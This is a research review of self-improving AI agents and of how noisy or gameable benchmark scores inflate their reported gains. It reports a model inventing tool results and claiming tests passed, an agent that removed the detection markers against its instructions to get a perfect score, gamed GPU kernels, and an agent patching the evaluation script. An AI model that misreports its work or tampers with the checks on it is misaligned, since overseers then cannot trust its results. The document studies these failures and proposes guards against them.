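In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice. The effect of even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent an extra tool, depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system therefore tests each change on a coding benchmark.

Replacing Schmidhuber's proof with a benchmark score gives up certainty, because the score is a noisy proxy. The score also covers only what the agent can do now, whereas the proof has to account for how a rewrite would affect later rewrites. But a proof can only establish that a change serves the goal as written, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal.

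### The archive and the staged tests

The search starts from one simple agent with two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. The language model never changes. A run produces 80 new agents, each in four steps.

1. The search picks a parent from an archive, which holds every earlier agent that can still edit code.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
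3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The evaluator tries the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets another 50. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200.

An agent's chance of being picked as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no working children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20% and also has none. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are about equally likely to be picked.

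Weak agents may thus still be useful later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues always picked the top scorer as the parent, the search reached only 39.7%, compared with 50.0% for the full system.

When o1 diagnoses a failure, it sees the benchmark's private tests and their results, so the tasks are not a held-out test. Its instructions ask for improvements that would help on any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no stored answers when they inspected the changes by hand. But the same tasks are used to propose changes, select agents and calculate the final score. Zhou and colleagues warn that this overlap can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks also come from only two projects, with 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool.

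### How much of the gain is real?

On SWE-bench, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first and best agents on all 225 Polyglot exercises. The first agent solved 14.2% and the best solved 30.7%.

A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. If all 80 agents had been exactly as good as the first, the luckiest would still have scored about 27%, so luck can't explain all of the 38%, though it probably explains some. Assuming that the full test repeated the earlier results on the 50 selection exercises, the best agent solved 50 of the other 175 and the first agent solved 25. The gain on these other exercises was 14 points, about 60% of the 24-point gain on the exercises used for selection.

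The SWE-bench result is less affected by luck, because a score on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points and few agents were tested on that many. But Zhang and colleagues report no score on the 300 unused tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of 500 they worked with. At their estimate of $350 for 60 tasks, testing the best agent on those 300 would have cost about $1,750, or somewhat more because better agents tend to use more computation. The whole search cost about $22,000.

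They did test whether the agents' improvements carry over to other benchmarks and language models.

| Agent from the search on | Tested on | Model used in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
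| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search had no exposure to Polyglot, yet it scored almost as high on that benchmark as the agent selected on it. Its new features included tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, which would help with almost any programming task.

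The agent from the Polyglot search gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which is about one standard error. With each of the two Claude models, it gained about three exercises. Zhang and colleagues cite the Claude results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but they look more like evidence that the search fitted the scaffold to o3-mini, the model it used for testing.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting agent, slightly less than its predecessor did, so the agent's crude tools were probably limiting the newer model. Part of the rise to 59.5% came from improving those tools, which an engineer could have done by hand.

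### Removing the markers

In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to stop agents from making false claims about using their tools. When given a long history, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to its record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 1 for avoiding imitated calls. If there were none, it could score up to 2, with the maximum given when the model used tools every time the agent called it.

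After 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 through a genuine attempt that included deleting invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. It had replaced the markers with a differently formatted record, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but it had no markers to copy, so the check detected nothing.

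The edit looks like routine tidying, with a comment about the code now using a structured format. It is unclear whether the agent understood the change's effect. Testing on more tasks wouldn't have exposed the loophole, because the candidate wrote the record used to score it. An evaluator that logged tool calls outside the agent's code would have closed it.

The agents couldn't see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but they give no rates. The perfect score shows that hiding the code isn't enough if the agent can edit the data the code reads.

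### Does a better coder make better changes?

The design depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing an agent is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues tested it by having the original agent make all the modifications while agents otherwise evolved as usual. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot's 50 selection exercises, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system.

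The Polyglot difference is only five exercises. The SWE-bench difference is more convincing, but the full search also cost more than twice as much as the version in which the original agent made all the changes. Better evidence is that 51% of the agents in the full SWE-bench search could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in that version. Improved agents apparently broke their offspring less often, though avoiding breakage is only part of finding good improvements.

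Later systems loosen the assumption in different ways. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform. This suits agents like the two ancestors whose own scores had dipped. Pooling results from several descendants should also reduce noise, but it can't correct a flaw in the tasks, because every descendant attempts the same ones.

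The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. New criteria could stop agents from relying on tricks that work on a fixed test. But a rising score may then mean that the evaluators have become more lenient, so a fixed test outside the loop is still necessary.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption fails outside programming, since learning to write better poetry does not teach an agent to edit its own code. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies both parts. It can therefore rewrite its procedure for proposing changes, which is fixed in the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

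On Polyglot, the median score of five hyperagent runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the exercises used for selection and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The final agents scored about 7 points lower on the full set than on the selection exercises, and the unselected starting agent scored almost 6 points lower. Most of the final gap therefore probably reflects harder exercises rather than inflation from selection.

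The more novel experiment measures the ability to improve. Hyperagents first evolved on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The researchers then froze the part that makes modifications and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, an unfamiliar task. The table shows the median gain in test accuracy, which is measured from 0 to 1.

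| What the search started with | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| A new hyperagent | 0.000 |
| Agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the first two tasks | 0.000 |
| The evolved task-solving part only | 0.100 |
| The evolved modifying part only | 0.620 |
| Both evolved parts | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications, which had acquired a record of past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked. This is direct evidence that a loop can get better at making improvements as well as at the tasks it practises.

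The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the starting agents scored zero for answering in the wrong format, so some of the 0.63 comes from fixing the format and not from better grading. An existing grader designed by people scored 0.67. In a longer search of 200 iterations, where the modifying part could keep changing, earlier experience gave the evolved hyperagents a faster start. They finished at 0.64 and new hyperagents at 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

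### ELITE: evolution without task scores

Ren and colleagues remove task scores from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, works as follows.

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. The agent implements each proposal in its own copy of the code.
3. Simple automatic checks reject copies that do not run or that break required interfaces.
4. The model compares the remaining copies, decides which changes fit together and writes them into one new agent. If this agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the old one.

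The loop has no score to raise, so it can overfit or game only the checks. Average performance collapsed without them, but they only establish that an agent runs, so the loop can accept a change that makes the agent worse. In one run with five accepted updates, performance fell twice, although it ended much higher than it began.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older two systems used results on the 60 tasks to guide their search. None of the three used the other two benchmarks until the search was over.

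| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE variant that keeps the top scorer | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The results for the first three systems are averages over three runs, while the variant's come from a single run. On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE is less than two tasks behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, without the advantage of selection on those tasks. On the other benchmarks, the two older systems lost almost all of their gain.

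The variant in the last row is a closer comparison. It also produces seven copies, but keeps the one that scores best on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks instead of combining them. It did better on SWE-bench Pro and worse on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so could chance in a single run.

Overfitting doesn't explain all the uneven gains. ELITE used no scores, yet it also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro (26 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (9) or Polyglot (5). The starting agent was probably especially ill-suited to SWE-bench Pro. In the one run Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, six of the first seven copies already scored between 77% and 83%. The first accepted update brought the agent to 82%, and later updates together added only 5 points, or three tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from a single round of repairs, and repeated self-improvement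 added little.

A test with Claude Opus 5.5 on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, gives better evidence of cumulative progress. The SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

### Scores on faulty tasks

All of these scores depend on the tests being right, and benchmark tests can be faulty. Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 tasks to do on a command line, and version 2.1 repaired 28 of them, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The faults included instructions that did not match the tests, outdated software and unsuitable resource limits.

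Suppose that 12 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks had tests that rejected every solution written from the instructions alone. An honest agent could then score at most 80%. To score 87% or 88%, an agent would have to pass at least four or five of the faulty tasks, either by learning what the tests check for or by recalling the original developers' fix. A search whose diagnosing model reads the private tests could learn what they check for.

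ELITE helps to separate these explanations because its loop receives no test results. It still reached 85.6%, so either most of the 60 tasks can be passed using the instructions alone or the language model had already memorised some of the published fixes. Comparing agents that use the same model doesn't show which is true, because they all share whatever the model memorised.

Tests that are too lax inflate scores instead of capping them. They accept incomplete solutions from every system, much as the test suites accepted GenProg's deletions, so an agent that scores 88% may have left far more than 12% of the problems unsolved. When three systems are within two tasks of one another, either kind of fault could determine their ranking.

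### Better scaffolds or more attempts?

Evolving a scaffold means running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues asked whether the gains come from the improved scaffold or simply from the extra attempts. They gave several methods the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

The simplest method made five independent attempts with the original scaffold. Another made five in sequence, each informed by the one before. Two other methods evolved the scaffold. One was an existing system that revises a shared scaffold after each round of tasks, and the other revised a separate scaffold for every task. Without access to the tests, the model chose its best answer from the independent attempts, and the other methods used their final version. With access, any attempt that passed counted as a success.

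| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving a shared scaffold | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Evolving a scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared scaffold was the worst use of the budget in both settings. With a single attempt per task, the scaffold evolved with access to the tests solved 69.7%, 2.1 points more than the original. That difference could easily be due to chance, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged scaffold differed by 2.5 points between the two settings. Wang and colleagues also report that evolved scaffolds generalised poorly to held-out tasks.

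The comparison answers their question, but a developer might weigh the costs differently. The developer pays for a better scaffold once, while making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task. The high scores in the right-hand column also depend on having a reliable test for every task, which real users seldom have.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents had learned to make several attempts and let a model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a starting agent that had no such procedure, and none of their baselines adds it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, making extra attempts and choosing among them in this way added about 4 points without tests. That would hardly account for a rise from 19.0% to 59.5%, so better tools must have contributed much of the gain.

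Scaffold evolution may have had little left to improve on Terminal-Bench, where capable models started with a well-designed scaffold. It did better on long games, which give more detailed feedback and require adapting to unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues found that evolving a scaffold for each task beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and by 11% on another collection of games.

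Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, found similar limits on a collection of text-based games. Evolved scaffolds raised progress by 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty, and the best scores on unseen levels of two simpler puzzles were 98% and 100%. Evolution brought no improvement on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, because the game was too hard for the underlying model and the scores gave the search little basis for choosing between scaffolds.

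## AIDE², an agent selected on scores it cannot see

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Weco AI's AIDE² separates the scores used to guide an agent's work from those used to decide whether the loop keeps the agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that AIDE² spent eight days rewriting a research agent and ended with one at least as good as the agent Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Most of these researchers also worked on SpecBench, which similarly compares visible and hidden tests.

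### Two loops and two scores

The inner loop is a research agent working on one task, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It writes a program, sees the program's public score and tries again. If *a* is the agent and *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th program it writes for a task, then

*x*ᵢ = *a*(earlier programs, their public scores).

The agent continues until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the language model and the cost of running the programs. It then submits one program of its choice. The evaluator scores this program on data the agent never sees, and averages these private scores over all *T* tasks to give the agent a grade:

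*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × (sum of the private scores of the submitted programs).

The outer loop has the same form, with whole agents in place of programs. At step *k*, an outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one so far:

*a*ₖ = *a*ₒᵤₜ(earlier agents, their grades).

The new agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher.

For example, suppose an agent has written two programs for a task. The first has a public score of 0.90 and a private score of 0.70, and the second has a public score of 0.85 and a private score of 0.82. If the agent always submits the program with the best public score, its private score will be 0.70. Rewriting the agent to prefer more robust programs could raise its private score to 0.82, even though its public score would fall.

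The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, solving difficult optimisation puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The evaluator runs each task several times and averages the results. The starting agent is a simplified version of AIDE, the greedy agent that Toledo and colleagues also started from. The inner agents use Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, while the outer agent uses Claude Opus 4.7.

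Every agent has the same budget for a task, so none can get a better grade by spending more. An agent can still fit more attempts into that budget by writing shorter prompts, which is a real gain in efficiency.

### What the separation prevents

An inner agent can't store the private answers in its program or adjust the program until the private score rises. Overfitting the public data lowers its grade. Across three runs, about a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on public scores. A loop that selected on public scores could have kept these. Some of them were probably lucky on the public data, so the figure doesn't show how many were overfitted.

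The outer loop has no such protection. It grades about 100 agents on the same private data, and the outer agent sees each grade before it writes the next version. It also examines the files each evaluation leaves behind. This is adaptive reuse of the private data, and the agent's code can carry what the outer agent learns from one grading to the next. A rewrite could add advice to the prompt that happens to suit the private data of a few tasks. Using varied tasks reduces the benefit of such changes but doesn't rule them out.

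Hambardzumyan and colleagues dealt with this problem in AIRA2 by keeping a second hidden set for the final choice. AIDE² chooses its final agent by the same grade that guided the search, so the grade is not a held-out test result. Srikanth and colleagues accept this and rely on outside benchmarks to show that the gains generalise.

### Seven improvements in 99 proposals

In the eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which this section calls the human-built agent, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs accepted fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

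Srikanth and colleagues call the seven improvements evidence of a sustained trend, but noise alone would produce a similar number. Suppose all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance. The second agent would have a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of records after the starting agent is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The three actual runs averaged 4.3, and by chance alone about one run in nine would have seven or more.

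The timing of the records is slightly better evidence of progress. Records set by chance become rarer as the best grade rises, so chance alone should produce only about two after step 10, but the run had five.

The rise of 0.075 is also hard to interpret without knowing the standard error of a grade. If 100 agents were equally good, the one with the highest grade should appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. Luck alone would therefore produce the whole rise if the standard error were 0.03, and a third of it if it were 0.01. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so a standard error of 0.01 or more is plausible.

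They also warn that a single lucky grade can derail the search, because the loop builds on the agent that received it. Rerunning the first and last agents on the same tasks and grading the new runs would have shown how much of the rise was luck, but not whether the agent had adapted to those tasks.

### Four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, and the results can answer both questions. ALE-Bench, MLE-bench and FML-bench contain new tasks from the same broad families as those used in the selection. WeatherBench 2 adds an unfamiliar type of task, in which the agent must improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The table gives each average score with its standard error, and higher scores are better.

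| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-bench (share of entrants beaten) | FML-bench (improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
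| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. On the first three, the difference was more than three times its standard error, so luck in the selection can't explain the whole rise. The weather result comes from only three runs of a single task, but both improved agents found the same kind of change to the weather model in all three runs, while the other two agents each found a comparable solution at most once.

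The rewrites after step 47 added less. The agent from step 47 scored slightly higher than the final agent on MLE-bench and WeatherBench 2, although both differences are within the noise, and the two scored almost the same on FML-bench. The final agent was clearly better only on ALE-Bench, which suggests that some of the later rise in the grade was luck or adaptation to the selection tasks.

The final agent's lead over the human-built agent also varies by benchmark. It is clear on ALE-Bench, about one standard error on MLE-bench, and much less than that on FML-bench. On ALE-Bench the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, so two years of engineering apparently brought no benefit on that kind of problem.

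Weco has a commercial interest in these results, because it offers customers an agent that searches for better code and lists improving agent scaffolds among its uses. It also built the human baseline, designed the selection tasks and ran the comparison. To show that the baseline is strong, Srikanth and colleagues compare it with six other agents on FML-bench. It comes first, but its margins are small compared with the noise, and they left out the agent that the benchmark's creators had introduced. A test against agents that other groups had built and tuned would be more convincing.

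The gains carry over to other language models. The FML-bench tests used GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, and the weather tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Srikanth and colleagues also ran the first and final agents on ALE-Bench and MLE-bench with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and raised the budget from $5 to $20 per run. The final agent did better than the first with every model, although the gain with Fable 5 on MLE-bench was within one standard error. On ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the first agent scored 1796 with Fable 5, a much more expensive model.

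This is a better record than that of the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent, which hardly helped other models. But the starting agent was easier to beat because it put its whole history into each prompt. At the higher budget, 48 of its 300 ALE-Bench runs ended early because the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window. The human-built agent had no such failures in the main tests.

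The outside tests cover only agents from the run with seven accepted rewrites, not the runs with two and four, so it is unclear how reliably the method produces an agent this good.

### What the final agent does differently

The starting agent always works on its highest-scoring program. The final agent labels each of its first drafts with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and later versions inherit the label. In most steps, it picks a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing effort between options. In its usual form, the rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n*/*m*) to an option's average score, where *n* is the number of steps so far and *m* is the number spent on that option.

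Suppose that after 20 steps, one strategy averages 0.80 over ten attempts and another averages 0.70 over two. Their bonuses are about 0.77 and 1.73, so the agent tries the less explored strategy next. In 30% of steps, it instead picks a strategy at random, favouring those with the best results. Every five steps, it also develops its best program under a different strategy, which lets it escape a dead end without starting again.

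The second large change is to the agent's memory. Instead of the full history, each prompt contains a short summary of the first program and the most recent ones. If at least 15% of the programs have failed to run, the agent also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench.

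Shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts, but that can't explain the gain on FML-bench, where the researchers limited the number of steps instead of the cost. Some of that gain may still come from fewer runs ending early, since five of the starting agent's 54 runs there exceeded the model's limit.

The final agent also includes several safeguards. Every prompt for writing code now includes a warning that hidden data will determine the score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise. If the model returns fewer than 40 characters of code, the agent prompts it again.

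Another safeguard was meant to stop the agent from submitting a program with one lucky score. It lowers each program's score according to its distance from the median of the top programs. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the outside tests and found that it never changed which program the agent submitted, because the penalty leaves the programs in the same order. For example, if the median is 0.80 and the penalty is half the distance, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.84 becomes 0.82.

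Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a web agency's summary of Weco's first announcement in July, had listed this rule as one of three defences against gaming. The later check shows why reading an agent's code isn't enough to tell what a safeguard does. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the final agent improve its performance and which are useless leftovers. Removing one part at a time and repeating the outside tests would help answer this.

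### Gaming on kernel tasks

The researchers measured gaming on KernelBench tasks, which were not part of the selection. They borrowed the design of Zhao and colleagues' earlier kernel experiments, in which an agent sees only how fast a kernel runs on its own. They put the kernels into programs that train three small networks, giving 38 kernel-program pairs. A pair counts as gamed if the kernel is more than 1.02 times as fast on its own, but in training it either keeps less than half of that speedup or crashes.

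| Agent | Share counted as gamed | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Agent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent's lead over the human-built agent is only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more persuasive. If the pairs were independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in 15. The agents worked on the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair could give a clearer answer, but Srikanth and colleagues report only the totals. Pairs that involve similar kernels are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent pairs would provide.

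The July figures were 63% for the starting agent and 34% for the final one, as The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) also reports. Noqta gives 42% for the human-built agent. If these percentages are also out of 38 pairs, they correspond to 24, 13 and 16 pairs respectively. The starting agent's count would then differ by three pairs between the two reports, which is the same size as the final agent's lead over the human-built one.

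"Gaming" is again too broad a label, because the count includes overfitting. The rate can also fall just because an agent finds fewer speedups, which would make it look more honest. This is because a kernel that is no faster on its own can't count as gamed. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how many kernels each agent sped up and how many of those speedups survived.

Srikanth and colleagues say the loop never explicitly optimised for the fall. That is true of kernels, but the loop did reward agents whose programs kept their scores on hidden data, so it may well have favoured caution about public scores. The new warning in every prompt could also explain much of the fall, since a warning about disqualification greatly reduced o3's gaming on the fine-tuning task. Adding the final agent's warning to the starting agent would be an easy way to test whether the other changes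 matter.

### A patch to the scoring script

The final agent contains a small patch that affected the evaluation itself. In one selection task, the private scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed, and the patch lets the other cases finish. The outer agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

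The repair seems to have been correct, since a program that fails one case in ten is better than one that fails them all. But it also shows that code under selection could change how the evaluator calculated its score. The same access might have allowed a patch that skipped failed cases or counted them as passed, and a loop that keeps whatever raises the score would keep that patch as readily as a correct one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that could edit the record used for scoring removed the markers and got a perfect score.

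Even a legitimate repair makes grades from before and after it hard to compare. Suppose there were 20 selection tasks and the fault had cut the score on one from 0.8 to zero. Repairing it would raise the grade by 0.04, more than half of the run's total rise, without making the agent better at research. Srikanth and colleagues don't report how much the patch contributed. If the human-built agent's 0.749 came from the unrepaired script, comparing it with grades from after the repair is unfair too. The outside benchmarks are unaffected, which is another reason to give them more weight than the grade.

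Cambridge MLSys' *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test limits how much a self-improving agent can improve, because the loop keeps only what the test rewards. The crashing script is an example, since it gave no credit for a nearly correct program. However, letting the agent improve the test itself is risky, because the loop can't distinguish a better test from an easier one. It would be safer to keep the scoring script where no agent can change it and let agents report faults to an engineer, who could then repair the script and regrade the earlier agents.

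### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals in the main run. After each accepted rewrite, this agent edited the new code, but none of the improved agents took over the editing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each parent modifies its own code. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes Weco's July claim to "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". The claim depends on a broad definition of recursive self-improvement. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) holds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, because the gains must also make the system better at producing further gains.

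Srikanth and colleagues tested for this separately in what they call the ignition test. They used the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in another three. All six runs started by improving the agent from step 47.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. That might mean the improved agent finds improvements faster, but with three runs each, one or two lucky early grades could produce the same pattern. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that the improved agent was not obviously worse at the job.

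More runs would help, but each would take about four days at the pace of the main run. If final grades typically varied by 0.01 between runs, the researchers would need about 16 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.01. They would also have to test each run's final agent on outside benchmarks, because the final grades are the best of many noisy scores.

The selection tasks may also leave too little room for a difference to appear. The main run ended at 0.778, within 0.004 of both averages in the ignition test. If agents of this kind can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks, a better improver would reach that level sooner but finish no higher. Harder tasks would better test whether it can reach a higher final score.

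According to Noqta, Weco said in July that it did not believe the current system was near an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement would speed up the next.

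## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the seven cases by what the search changed, how the evaluator scored it, and how far the score differed from an independent check.

| Case | Component improved | Proxy score | Independent check | Kind of failure | Size of the gap | Guard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Faulty programs | Tests passed | Corrected scripts and manual analysis | Gaming and overfitting | 55 reported repairs, 2 correct | New tests |
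| AI CUDA Engineer | GPU kernels | Speedup over PyTorch | Outsiders' tests, then a filtered task set | Gaming and flawed tasks | Average speedup of 3.13, or 1.49 without flawed tasks (newer version) | Stricter tolerance, varied sizes |
| Metal kernels | Apple GPU kernels | Speed on three configurations | Speed and correctness on a fourth | Mostly fingerprinting | 16 of 53 wins did not carry over | Hidden configuration |
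| AlphaEvolve | Scheduler, kernels, chip circuit | Simulated or measured efficiency | Unused workloads, production measurements | Loopholes in some mathematical problems | Not reported | Exact checks, proofs, expert review |
| Research agents | Models and training code | Validation score | Hidden test set | Mostly noise, some gaming | Medal rate up to 9–13 points below the best choice of program | Fixed, hidden validation data |
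| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent scaffold | Coding tasks solved | Unused exercises, other benchmarks | Noise and overfitting, gaming in a side trial | 24-point gain shrank to 14 | Tests on other tasks and models |
| AIDE² | Research agent's code | Average private score | Four outside benchmarks, kernels in training | Probably noise, some gaming on kernels | 12 of 38 kernel tests counted as gamed | Private scores kept from the inner agent |

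The gaps are in different units, but four of them convert into a rough share of the apparent gain that survived the check. Only 2 of GenProg's 55 repairs held up, or 4%. The newer AI CUDA Engineer's average gain over PyTorch fell from 213% to 49%, or 23% of the original figure. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept about 60% of its gain on Polyglot, and 70% of the Metal kernels' wins carried over. Two of these figures count wins and two measure the size of a gain, so the difference between 60% and 70% means little, though the larger gap between the two lowest shares and the two highest is probably meaningful. In the two lowest cases, the evaluator gave credit for work that a program had not done or that nobody needed. In the other two, the evaluator worked as intended but tested too little.

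Publication also helped, because outsiders could test GenProg's patches and Sakana's kernels. Nobody outside Google has had a comparable chance to test AlphaEvolve's production results, so the lack of reported gaming is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an open system.

### Which guard catches which failure

| Guard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | Wrong or missing output on tested inputs | Slow code in untested cases, cached answers | Reference answers, less guidance for the search |
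| Fresh inputs | Stored answers | Branches that recognise a size, answers left in memory | A correct answer for every new input |
| Hidden configurations | Neglected branches and other overfitting | Configurations a model can guess, flaws shared by both tests | Extra runs, and less value with each reuse |
| Whole-program measurement | Speedups that never reach the user | Real gains too small to measure | Long, expensive runs |
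| Code scans | Explicit branches, forbidden commands | Problems that leave no visible pattern in the code | Very little, apart from false alarms |
| Language-model judges | Stored answers, altered tests | Subtle faults, especially in long programs | Model calls, and checks of the judge itself |
| Repeated measurement | Lucky scores | Overfitting and gaming | Running time multiplied by the number of repeats |
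| Human review | Tricks that nobody anticipated, unfair tests | Slowdowns that depend on the hardware | Skilled labour |

Some guards make other failures harder to notice. A kernel that returns cached output does so on every run, so repeated measurement makes its false speedup look more reliable. A strict correctness gate can have a similar effect, because an engineer who knows the output is right may look less closely at the speed.

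Hidden configurations caught the widest range of failures in the Metal experiment, as long as a model could not guess them. Gallego identifies three kinds that worked: those that changed the distribution of the input data, those that ran the same code in a heavier mode, and those that used arithmetic the search had never executed.

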